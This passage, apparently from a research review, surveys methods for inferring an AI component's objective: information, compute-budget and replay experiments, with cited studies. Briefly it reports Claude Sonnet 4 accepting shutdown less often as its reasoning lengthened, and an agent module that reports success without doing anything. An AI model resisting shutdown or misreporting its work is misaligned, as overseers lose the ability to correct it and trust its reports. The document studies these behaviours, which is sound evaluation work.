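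*Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) shows that NIAC is a special case of the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a test for consistent purchases. In NIAC, changing the decision problem corresponds to changing the prices.

Caplin and Dean also ran experiments with people. Their subjects learned more when the rewards were higher, and focused more on distinguishing certain states when doing so became more important. The results were clearly inconsistent with theories in which incentives don't affect learning.

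Some components may be unable to learn more when the stakes rise. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) develop a test for decision-makers whose set of possible ways to learn is fixed. Incentives can change what these decision-makers attend to, but not how much attention they have. Suppose we reverse the accuracies in the example, so that the decision-maker is right three-quarters of the time in A and two-thirds of the time in B. This passes NIAC, because better information may have been worth the extra effort only in A. But it doesn't fit a fixed capacity, because the decision-maker could then have used the better information in B with no extra effort.

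When several players choose how much to learn, they also respond to one another. In *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition*, Jeong (2025) shows that variables affecting only one player's payoff can still identify the payoffs in such a game.

### When the component's model of the world is unknown

The gate needs only one belief, the probability of a fault. A component that plans must also predict what its actions will cause, and those predictions may be hard to discover. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an agent in a new environment without access to its internal model. They assume the agent maximises expected utility according to some causal model, and the observer sees the utility each decision produces. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning it correctly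 predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it.

Even this may not be enough. In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common types of patient. Two of the types have healthy blood pressure, and treatment 0 cures one of these while treatment 1 cures both. Suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. The observer has never seen what either treatment does for the other three types when their blood pressure is healthy.

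Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have. In one, treatment 1 would cure two of those three types and treatment 0 would cure none, so in total treatment 1 would cure four types and treatment 0 would cure one. In the other, treatment 0 would cure all three and treatment 1 would cure none, so in total treatment 0 would cure four types and treatment 1 would cure two. Both models fit everything the observer has seen. The AI wants to cure patients in both, so its choice for the new patients depends on which model it has.

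The observer can at least determine that the cure rate the AI expects from treatment 1 is between 0.4 lower and 0.8 higher than the rate it expects from treatment 0. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

The limits are tighter when the new conditions were already common. Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients had healthy blood pressure, and that treatment 1 would cure 80 of those 90 while treatment 0 would cure 40. Even if treatment 0 cured all of the other ten patients and treatment 1 cured none of them, treatment 1 would cure 80 patients in total and treatment 0 would cure 50. Any grounded AI whose objective was to cure patients would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent that is grounded in several environments can also tighten the limits. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer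 can't rule out any decision.

These limits apply when the observer knows the objective. The agent may instead pursue a proxy, such as its own idea of recovery. Suppose at least 90% of recorded recoveries also count as recoveries by the agent's standard. Then the observer can guarantee only that treatment 1 is no more than 0.64 worse by that standard, compared with 0.4 before. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to the recorded outcome, the agent's past behaviour would not constrain its choice in the new environment.

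An unexpected choice after a perturbation is therefore weak evidence of an unexpected objective. Two AIs that share the objective of curing patients could choose different treatments as soon as the second drug is introduced. An experimenter can reduce this ambiguity by letting the component learn what its actions do under the new conditions, and only then recording its choices.

Some of an agent's beliefs can't be determined from its behaviour, even in the original environment. One example is whether the agent expects that a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is consistent with the agent expecting this, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the agent intends to be unfair in this sense.

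### Controlling what agents see of each other

Components also receive information about each other, and an experimenter can change that information without changing their tasks. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small language model play six games for 20 rounds each. By default, each agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The researchers then added between 0 and 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions, with 90 being enough for every agent to see the past actions of all the others.

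All agents had the same model, settings and instructions, and their prompts differed between conditions only in the block that listed what they could see of their peers. They could not send messages, and the links never revealed payoffs or current choices. The researchers ran each condition 12 times.

They also estimated how agents responded to the peers they could see. The last column of the table shows how much an agent's action changed when the average previous action of those peers rose by one unit. The estimate controls for the agent's own previous action and the actions of peers it could not see.

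| Game | Group score with no links | Group score with all 90 links | Response to observed peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 | 0.16 |
| Guessing numbers that must add up to a target | −8,640 | −5,665 | 0.49 |
| Stag hunt in which all ten must take part | 2,082 | 2,408 | 0.66 |
| Contributing to a public good | 9,299 | 5,514 | 0.38 |
| Public good that requires a minimum total | 3,628 | 2,793 | 0.49 |
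| Going to a bar that may be crowded | 192 | 125 | −0.10 |

Scores tended to rise with more links in the first two games and to fall in the last three. The stag hunt showed no significant trend. Agents moved towards what their observed peers had done in every game except the bar game, where they moved away from it, as one would expect when crowding lowers scores.

The score also depended on which agents saw which others. With 40 links, the public-goods group scored about 30% less when the links formed two clusters joined by a bridge than when a few agents acted as hubs.

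The researchers changed the links for the whole group, and the agents then reacted to each other for many rounds, so the group scores don't isolate any one agent's response. The estimated responses come closer to doing this because they concern individual choices. They show that the agents used the information, but they don't identify the objective the agents used it for.

The public-goods game shows why. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens a round, and every token returned 0.5 to the agent that gave it and 5 to the group as a whole. An agent that cared only about its own payoff in the current round would contribute nothing, whatever its peers had done. The positive response counts against that explanation, but at least three others remain:

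- The agent prefers to contribute about as much as its peers do.
- It copies the numbers in its prompt, without serving any objective by doing so.
- It cares only about its own total payoff, but expects its contributions to encourage others. Giving a token costs it 0.5, and each token that others add later returns 0.5 to it. Giving therefore pays if it expects each of its tokens to lead the others to add more than one.

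The third explanation combines a selfish objective with a belief about the other agents, so it is another case in which different combinations of belief and objective can produce the same behaviour. An experimenter could test it by telling one agent that the current round is the last. An agent that gives only to encourage others should then stop giving. The experimenter could separate the other two explanations by showing the agent contributions labelled as coming from an unrelated group. An agent that wants to match its own group should ignore them, but one that copies whatever numbers it sees will still shift its contributions towards them.

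## What does changing a component's compute budget reveal?

A component can have all the relevant information and options but too little compute to work out which option is best. Changing its compute budget can show whether an odd choice came from its objective or from a search that stopped too early. But the budget may also determine how much the component influences the system's output, so the output can change even when the component's objective stays the same.

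### Short search or short-term preference?

Suppose a component can take a reward of 3 now, or wait and collect 10 two steps later. If it searches only one step ahead, it doesn't find the 10, so it takes the 3. An observer can't tell from this choice whether the component failed to find the later reward or heavily discounts future rewards.

The experimenter then gives the component enough compute for a three-step search, which reaches the 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, so the component waits for it. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 10 × 0.5² = 2.5, so the component still takes the 3. If the component switches to the 10, its discount factor must be above √0.3, or about 0.55, and it took the 3 earlier because its search was too short to reach the 10.

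If the component doesn't switch, it may discount the future steeply, or it may discount it only slightly but place little value on the later reward. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by moving the later reward one step closer. The table shows what three components would do, with the value of waiting in brackets.

| Component | One-step search | Three-step search | Three-step search, later reward one step closer |
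|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9, values the later reward at 10 | Takes 3 | Waits (8.1) | Waits (9) |
| Discount factor 0.5, values the later reward at 10 | Takes 3 | Takes 3 (2.5) | Waits (5) |
| Discount factor 0.9, values the later reward at 3 | Takes 3 | Takes 3 (2.43) | Takes 3 (2.7) |

Changing the search depth therefore distinguishes a short search from some preferences but not others. A component that ignored the extra compute and kept searching one step ahead would take the 3 every time, like the component in the bottom row.

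A component may also have a stored value for waiting, which it can use without searching. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual goal-directed spectrum* proposes that people simulate the future as far as their time and memory allow, then add a remembered value for everything beyond that point. If a component had learned from experience that waiting is worth about 8, it would wait even with a one-step search, and a larger budget would not change its choice. Budget experiments are therefore more informative in situations that are new to the component.

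### Why more compute has to help

The example relies on the assumption that a deeper search makes the component better at achieving its objective. Without this assumption, no series of budgets can show whether the component's objective is to get the rewards or to avoid them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's sign-flipped pair is enough to prove this. Let p_β be the component's decision procedure with budget β, R its reward function, and π_β the policy that the observer records at that budget. Reversing the signs of both the procedure and the reward leaves the policy unchanged at every budget, including budgets that the experimenter never tried:

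−p_β(−R) = p_β(R) = π_β.

The two explanations disagree about whether compute helps. Let V(π; R) be the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average under R. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the total, so

V(π_β; −R) = −V(π_β; R).

In the example, the patient component earns 3 with a one-step search and 8.1 with a three-step search. Under the sign-flipped explanation, it earns −3 and then −8.1, so it does worse with more compute. We can reject that explanation under the monotone-improvement assumption, which is that more compute never makes a component worse at pursuing its objective.

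The assumption helps only if the value of the component's choices changes with the budget. A component that takes the 3 at both budgets gets 3 each time under one explanation and −3 each time under the other. Its result doesn't get worse under either, so the assumption can't distinguish them. A component that is indifferent to everything also satisfies the assumption, unless we require at least one increase in compute to improve the result.

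Even under the monotone-improvement assumption, we can't rule out a version of Armstrong and Mindermann's component whose objective is to do exactly what it does. If it is rewarded only for doing whatever it does with a three-step search, it fails to get that reward with a one-step search, so more compute helps it, as the assumption requires. We can use the assumption to determine whether a component seeks or avoids the rewards we have in mind, but not whether those are the right rewards to consider.

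### Interrupting a choice

Economists have tested a similar assumption on people by recording their choices before they finish deciding. In an experiment in *Search and Satisficing* (Caplin, Dean and Martin, 2011), students chose among amounts of money expressed as sums written in words. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option required three or seven additions and subtractions. The students could select an option at any time and change it as often as they liked.

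A computer picked a random moment within two minutes and paid each student for the option selected at that moment. The students didn't know the moment in advance, so they had a reason to select a better option as soon as they found one. The researchers call the sequence of selections "choice process data".

If more time helps, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the one it replaces. In about 90% of rounds, every switch met this condition. By this measure, 68 of the 76 students were more consistent than 95% of simulated students who switched at random.

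Their final choices looked much less sensible. In a standard version of the task, where only the final selection counted, students missed the best option in 38% of rounds. With 40 options and seven operations each, they missed it in 65%. Their earlier switches show that they were looking for more money and stopped too soon, but an observer who treated final choices as preferences would conclude that students often prefer less money.

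Caplin and colleagues explain most of this behaviour by satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough. They estimated that students stopped once they found an option worth $9.54 on lists of ten simple sums and $15.54 on lists of 40. With 40 complicated sums, this threshold fell to $10.84. The students wanted money in every case, so the differences don't reflect different objectives. They don't reflect optimal search either, because in the researchers' model of it the threshold doesn't depend on the length of the list.

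As with limited attention, final choices alone can't test this explanation, because any choice would fit it if people may search in a different order each time. The intermediate selections provide the evidence needed to test it.

An experimenter could interrupt an AI component in the same way. They wouldn't know the value of each option, but could treat every switch as a revealed preference for the new option over the old one. If the component switched from option a to option b in one run and from b to a in another, either its objective would be unstable or extra compute would not always help it.

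Inferring a component's preference from an interrupted answer requires the component to keep its best answer ready. A language model told that it has thousands of tokens left may write a placeholder, which the experimenter could mistake for a preference. Interruptions can also discourage search, because later work is less likely to count. When students chose among ten complicated options, they missed the best one in 47% of rounds if the computer could stop them at random, compared with 24% in the standard task.

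### Inferring the budget from behaviour

An experimenter who can't control a component's compute budget may try to infer it together with the objective. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with an agent in a maze. The agent goes to a blue star when it is the only one available, but prefers an orange star when it can choose. In another maze, the orange star is just as valuable and no further away, but the route to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star instead.

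A common model of imperfect choice assumes that agents make random errors, and that they make costly errors less often. This model can't explain the change, because the best route to the orange star has the same value in both mazes. Limited search can. Jacob and colleagues therefore treat the amount of search as an unknown "inference budget", and write the probability that an agent takes action a in state s as

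P(a | s) = Σ_β P(β) π(a | s; R, β).

Here P(β) is the probability that the agent has budget β, and π gives its choice probabilities with that budget and reward function R. The method looks for the rewards and budget probabilities that make the observed actions most likely. It uses search procedures that can stop at any point and still return an answer, so a single long search also gives the answer for every smaller budget.

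To test the method, the researchers simulated agents with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in mazes with five exits. The method recovered these budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for the model with random errors. The researchers attribute its remaining mistakes to errors in the rewards it inferred for the exits, so it recovered the agents' budgets more accurately than their rewards.

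These were favourable conditions, because the simulated agents used exactly the search procedure that the method assumed. In a test on human chess games, the researchers assumed that players wanted to win and inferred only how much they searched. The estimates rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed for the game. This suggests that the inferred budgets reflect something real, but it doesn't test whether the method can recover an unknown objective.

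Directly setting a component's compute budget removes one unknown, but the experimenter still has to know what the component does with the compute. We could interpret the choice between 3 and 10 only because we knew that the larger budget allowed a three-step search.

### Occupying people with a second task

Psychologists can reduce the mental resources available for a decision by giving people a second task to do at the same time. Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) did this in *The Curse of Planning* to study two ways of learning from rewards. A "model-free" learner repeats actions that were rewarded in the past, while a "model-based" learner works out where each action is likely to lead, which takes more effort.

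A two-step task can tell them apart. A person chooses between two symbols, A and B, each of which usually leads to its own pair of further symbols. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) used a version in which each symbol led to its own pair 70% of the time and to the other pair 30% of the time. The person then chose from the pair shown and sometimes won money.

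Suppose a person chooses A, ends up with the pair that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner will tend to choose A again because A just led to a win. A model-based learner will tend to choose B because B is more likely to lead back to the winning pair. Both are trying to win money, but an observer who knew nothing about the task might think they have opposite preferences.

Otto and colleagues found that a demanding second task made people rely more on model-free learning. Economides and colleagues found the same in 22 people who had not practised. In the second task, participants had to remember which of two numbers was larger in value and which was larger in print. This reduced their use of model-based learning by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

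Training removed this effect. Another 23 people practised the two-step task for two days without the second task. When they had to do both tasks on the third day, their use of model-based learning didn't detectably fall. Like the people without practice, they still became slower to learn from recent rewards and more random in their choices.

Cutting an AI component's compute might shorten its search in a new task but leave its choices in a well-practised task unchanged. If its choices stay the same after the cut, the component may no longer need the extra compute.

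### Thinking time in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the game with a reward of 1 for each box placed on a target, a reward of 10 for finishing the level, and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. They could give the trained network extra compute through "thinking steps", during which it kept receiving the same image and its moves had no effect.

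Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. In levels that it solved only with these steps, the network without them pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. As in the choice between 3 now and 10 later, it collected a quick reward of 1 and lost the chance of earning 10. Its success with the extra compute shows that, in these levels at least, it had started pushing before it had a good plan. An observer who saw only the failures might conclude instead that the network cares more about placing boxes quickly than about finishing.

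Evidence from inside the network supports this explanation. The researchers trained linear models, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where each box would go. During the thinking steps, the predicted plan became longer and matched the network's later moves more closely. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same gradual refinement over five thinking steps in an agent of this type.

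The network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles seem to have given it extra compute for planning, rather than reflecting a preference for walking in circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the network to take six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They also replaced circles with an equal number of thinking steps, just as the network was about to begin them. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

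An experimenter who limits a component's compute should check whether the component can compensate, such as by taking extra turns or calling another model. More compute also doesn't always help. The Sokoban network solved slightly fewer levels when it had more than 16 thinking steps.

### Reasoning length in language models

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often request more or less of it. This makes them convenient for budget experiments, but they can violate monotone improvement much more seriously than the Sokoban network did.

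*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested models on simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematics in the middle. A model might read that you have an apple and an orange, followed by some probabilities, and then have to work out how many fruits you have. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. Its written reasoning suggests that the irrelevant details distracted it. If we assumed that more compute always helps, we would have to conclude that the model was trying to give wrong answers.

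The same model predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. If the model's objective had been to predict badly, we would not expect the examples to improve its predictions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that more reasoning could also reduce performance on questions that depend on knowledge.

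Before using changes in compute to infer an unknown objective, an experimenter should check that more compute helps the component on similar tasks with known answers. This check is especially important for the most striking result from Gema and colleagues, who asked models about self-preservation, such as whether they would be okay with being unplugged. As reasoning increased, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% to 72% for DeepSeek R1.

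Sonnet 4 became less accurate on the counting questions when it reasoned for longer, so we can't assume that its longer answers are the better guide to its objective. Those answers may show a desire to survive that is missing from its short answers, but in them the model often questioned whether its preference was real or simulated. It was also asked only what it would say about being turned off, and was given no choice that would affect whether this happened. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

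The method used to vary reasoning length can also affect the result. In one setup, Gema and colleagues combined token limits with instructions such as "think harder", which changed what the model was told as well as its budget. In another, they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. This kept the instructions the same, but the comparison was passive observation because nobody set the amount of reasoning. A particular answer may be longer because the model's reasoning was already confused.

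Requesting a budget may not change how much a model reasons. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) asked four reasoning models to stay within different token limits and recorded how many reasoning tokens they used on average.

| Model | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
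| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's token limits into effort levels, and all three limits produced almost the same amount of reasoning. If GPT-5.1 made the same choice under limits of 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, we would learn nothing about its objective, because its compute had hardly changed. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls.

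Kraishan used these limits to test whether more reasoning makes models less sensitive to irrelevant features of a decision, such as an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. More reasoning did not reliably reduce this sensitivity in any of the four models. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced the arbitrary number's influence on all five relevant questions, but with so few questions this could be due to chance. The models' sensitivity therefore seems to depend on more than the amount of reasoning.

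More reasoning can also change how a model understands its instructions. People usually take "some" to mean "some but not all", although logically it can include all. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking made most of the tested models read at least one of the words "some" and "or" more literally. If we told a component to delete some of the files in a folder, it might leave a few when it answered quickly but decide after thinking longer that it could delete them all. Its objective could be to follow the instruction in both cases.

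The effort a model puts into each task doesn't reliably show what it values. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes an exam in which models had to divide one token budget among questions worth different numbers of points. The models spent most effort on the early questions and took little account of the points. When asked to plan first, they spread their effort more evenly but still didn't favour the questions worth more points. An analyst who treated effort as a measure of value would conclude that the models valued the early questions most.

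### Influence on a shared output

Compute can change a system's output even if every component already pursues its objective as well as possible. Suppose two components, A and B, take turns adjusting a number. A pulls it towards 0 with weight 1, and B pulls it towards 9 with weight 2. It settles at the weighted average,

(1 × 0 + 2 × 9) / (1 + 2) = 6.

*Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle, 2025) analyses a more general version. Two simplified language models take turns updating a shared estimate, each moving it a little towards its own target. When the updates are small, the estimate settles at a compromise that generally matches neither target. The weight of each target in the compromise depends on the examples in each agent's prompt, and an agent can have more influence over some parts of the estimate than others.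 Compute would also affect the weights if it let one agent make more updates per turn. Making two small updates for each one by its partner would about double an agent's influence.

Suppose that halving a component's compute halves its weight. Halving both budgets then leaves the output at 6, because only the ratio of the weights matters. Halving B's budget alone changes the output to (1 × 0 + 1 × 9) / 2 = 4.5, and setting it to zero changes the output to 0, because only A then affects it.

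We can recover both targets from the full, half and zero settings of B's budget. Let a and b be the unknown targets of A and B, and r the ratio of B's weight to A's at full compute. The three outputs give

a = 0,

(a + rb) / (1 + r) = 6,

(a + ½rb) / (1 + ½r) = 4.5.

Since a is 0, the second equation gives rb = 6 + 6r, and the third gives rb = 9 + 4.5r. Both hold only if r = 2, and then b = 9. Like a distribution factor in economics, the budget changes the components' relative weights without changing their targets. Varying it identifies the targets here only because we know how the system combines them and how halving the budget affects B's weight.

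If we are wrong about how compute affects B's weight, we can infer the wrong target. Suppose that halving B's compute reduces its weight to 60% of its full value. The same three outputs then imply that the two components have equal weights at full compute and that B's target is 12. To find out whether B's target is 9 or 12, the experimenter can set A's budget to zero and see where the output settles. The experimenter then knows both targets and can calculate the ratio of the weights from the original output of 6, without assuming how halving a component's budget changes its weight.

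A smaller budget might also make B worse at finding its target without reducing its influence. If B keeps its weight of 2 but mistakenly aims for 6.75, the output again falls to 4.5. To distinguish this from a loss of influence, the experimenter can let B act alone with half its compute. The output will settle at 6.75 if B is aiming badly and at 9 if it has only lost influence. If the system records B's proposals separately, the experimenter can see what B was aiming for without removing A.

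A larger budget can reduce a component's influence by making it slower. *Late but Valuable* (2026) studied language models whose decisions were useful only if made in time. The share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort, although a change in the provider's service may have contributed. Suppose B's answers arrived at these rates and the system ignored any that took longer than ten seconds. The output would be 6 when B answered in time and 0 when it didn't, so the average would fall from 5.99 to 5.47. An observer who saw only the average might think B had begun to aim for a lower output, but recording when each answer arrived would show that B had missed more deadlines.

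## How can one component be changed while the rest is held fixed?

Agents in a team read each other's messages, so changing one agent usually changes what the others do. If the team then produces a different output, the experimenter can't tell how much of the difference came from the agent they changed. One solution is to record the other agents' messages in one run and replay them in the next.

### A replay protocol

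Consider a made-up team that chooses between two suppliers, X and Y. A Researcher collects facts, an Analyst drafts a recommendation, a Reviewer comments on the draft, and the Analyst then makes the final choice. To study the Analyst's objective, we show it a new test report in which X did badly. The experiment has six steps:

1. Run the team normally and log everything each agent receives and produces. This includes prompts, messages, tool results, model settings, and any files or databases the agents change.
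2. Save the state of the system just before the Analyst writes its draft. Restore that state, continue without changing anything, and check that the restored run behaves like the original.
3. Restore the state again and give the Analyst the test report. When the Reviewer's turn comes, insert its message from the log instead of running it.
4. Repeat this with many random seeds, and run the same number of replays without the report.
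5. Restore the state with the report once more, but let the Reviewer respond freely. Repeat this with many seeds too.
6. Compare the Analyst's choices in the three sets of runs.

The same steps work if we lower the Analyst's token limit or remove one of its tools instead.

A log of messages is not enough for the first step. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could not restart runs from published message logs for *DoVer*, their method for debugging teams of agents, so they had to collect new runs and save a checkpoint at every step. Messages also leave out much of the information an agent had. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that a supervising agent often cannot see the context window and reasoning of the agent it supervises, even without deliberate concealment.

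The unchanged replays in step 4 serve as a placebo control. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the same control to test whether replacing one action repairs a failed run. It replays both the original action and the replacement from the same restored state, then subtracts the original's success rate from the replacement's. This removes successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second try.

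Both sets need enough runs. If the Analyst picks X in 80% of 100 unchanged runs and 50% of 100 changed ones, the margin of error on the 30-point difference is about 13 points. With five runs of each, it would be about 56 points.

### Does the replay match the original run?

A restored system can look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times and continued with a fixed rule instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

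The saved states left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool would fail. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored this position too, all the differences disappeared. They would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies only with each other, or compared only the final scores, which were the same throughout.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem when they re-executed the code that agents had written in 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They compared the printed output, database changes and test results with those of the original runs. With the settings they could reconstruct, 42 runs matched on all three. When they also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched.

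In 25 of the 29 mismatches under the first method, the first difference was in the text of a temporary login token, and 24 of these runs ended with the same databases and test results as the original. Such mismatches are mostly harmless if we only re-execute old code, but a live agent would read the new text and might respond to it.

Two restored systems can match on all three checks and still behave differently later. In one case, two reconstructions passed but had handled login tokens differently. After the same logout command, one could still add to a playlist with an earlier token, while the other returned an authentication error. An experimenter who continued from these two states might mistake this difference for an effect of the perturbation.

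Exact replay may be impossible when a model runs on a provider's servers, because the same request can produce different answers. In that case, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend deciding how large a difference is acceptable, then comparing many restored runs with many original ones. They note that none of the papers they reviewed on earlier replay methods, including DoVer, reported how closely restored runs matched the originals.

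### Direct and total effects

Suppose the supplier experiment gives these results:

| | Draft recommends X | Final choice is X |
|---|---|---|
| No report, Reviewer's messages replayed | 80% | 80% |
| Report, Reviewer's messages replayed | 50% | 55% |
| Report, Reviewer responds freely | 50% | 70% |

The *direct effect* is how much the perturbation changes the component's choices while the other components' outputs stay frozen. The *total effect* is how much it changes them when the others can respond. Let Y(c, m) be the share of runs in which the Analyst finally chooses X. Here c is 1 if the Analyst has the report and 0 if it doesn't, m₀ stands for the Reviewer's recorded messages, and m₁ for the messages it sends when it responds freely to the new drafts. Then

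direct effect = Y(1, m₀) − Y(0, m₀) = 55 − 80 = −25 points,

total effect = Y(1, m₁) − Y(0, m₀) = 70 − 80 = −10 points.

The difference of 15 points comes from the Reviewer, which defends X when it sees a draft that recommends Y.

The direct effect is the better guide to the Analyst's objective, because the total effect also depends on the Reviewer. From the total effect alone, we might conclude that the Analyst gives little weight to test results. But if we replaced the Reviewer with one that endorsed every draft, the final choices would match the drafts and the total effect would be −30 points, even though the Analyst hadn't changed. The total effect is the relevant one for deciding whether to give the Analyst such reports in future.

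Freezing the Reviewer's messages does not freeze what the Analyst expects from the Reviewer. The Analyst might draft a recommendation for Y only because it expects the Reviewer to approve. To test this, we would have to change how the Reviewer behaves and give the Analyst time to learn about the change, as with the partner in the stag hunt.

Sometimes we can measure a direct effect without sampling many answers. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) describes a "message rerun", which keeps the task and the earlier conversation fixed and measures how one agent's message changes the probability that another agent assigns to each possible answer. A small shift in these probabilities can show an effect even if the most likely answer did not change.

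To measure the total effect of a change, the experimenter has to rerun the rest of the interaction. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that in repeated games between language models, a changed action becomes part of the history that later decisions depend on. An experimenter who changes one output without regenerating the later moves can therefore miss most of the effect.

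An overall effect near zero can also hide two large, opposing effects. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) examines agents that exchange internal representations instead of text. For one small model solving school mathematics problems, communication lowered accuracy by only 1.00 point overall. But receiving a message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing that message with one about the right problem raised it by 5.17 points, so the model was using the content of the messages.

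### Components that never reach the output

Perturbing a component can't change the system's output if nothing the component computes reaches that output. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited an agent system whose documentation lists 25 modules named after ideas such as theory of mind and causal reasoning. For each module, they asked what it computes, whether that computation is a real algorithm, whether the result reaches any output, and what side effects it has.

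None of the 25 modules affected what the system did next. In 18 of them, the result never reached an output. Four others added only decorative text or unused metadata. In two more, the system discarded the results or reported success without doing anything. The last module called a language model but did not use seven results it had already computed.

Some modules looked active but were faulty. One was connected to four others but never called them, and another produced the same output for five different inputs. Chen and colleagues repaired some of the faults. After they fixed the planning module, its success rate on test tasks rose from 2.8% to 100%.

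These numbers come from one system, so we can't use them to estimate how common such modules are. Language models carried out the audit, and nobody measured how well separate auditors would agree. However, the researchers recorded the relevant lines of code for every verdict. They also wrote down 61 predictions before running 12 experiments on the modules, and the experiments confirmed 53 of them.

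Before perturbing a component, an experimenter should check that the new information reaches it and that its choices affect the rest of the system. If either condition fails, the system's output will stay the same whatever the component's objective is. The component's choices may still change if the information reaches it, but training on the system's results can't have shaped choices that never affected those results.

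The audit also found a module that affected others without sending them anything. Its memory encoder reset the program's shared random number generator each time it ran, which changed random choices elsewhere. Replaying messages would not have blocked this effect, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

### Components that cover for each other

A component may look useless when we remove it because another takes over its work, as with the two office agents that held the same role. Suppose two agents, A and B, together add 40 points to a team's score. The table shows, for three cases, how many points the team would lose if we removed one agent or both. The interaction is the loss from removing both agents minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

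| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent can do the whole job | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Each does half the job | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| The job needs both agents | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |

In the top row, only removing both agents shows that the team needs at least one.

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, tested whether a system can learn how its own units interact by disabling them. He built an artificial network in which he knew which units were essential, which pairs were redundant, and which pairs worked only in combination. The system disabled its units one at a time and in pairs, and learned to predict the effects of interventions it had not tried. It identified the redundant pairs well but did not reliably identify the pairs that worked only in combination. When it tried 56 pairs instead of 4,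 its average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148.

When one part of a language model is disabled, the remaining parts can make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. Tomaszewski cites a 2026 analysis by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which found that ranking a network's parts one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on other parts.

Replaying the other agents' messages stops them from compensating for the change, so their compensation does not affect the direct effect. The agent under study can still compensate internally. If we take away the Analyst's calculator, for instance, it may do the sums in its reasoning and choose the same supplier. We should not infer from its unchanged choice that it doesn't care about costs.

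### Function is not objective

Disabling a component can show what it does without showing its objective. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained agents to move through small grids and reach a target. They penalised long connections between the agents' neurons, and the networks divided into modules. They then disabled individual modules by setting all their parameters to a large negative number.

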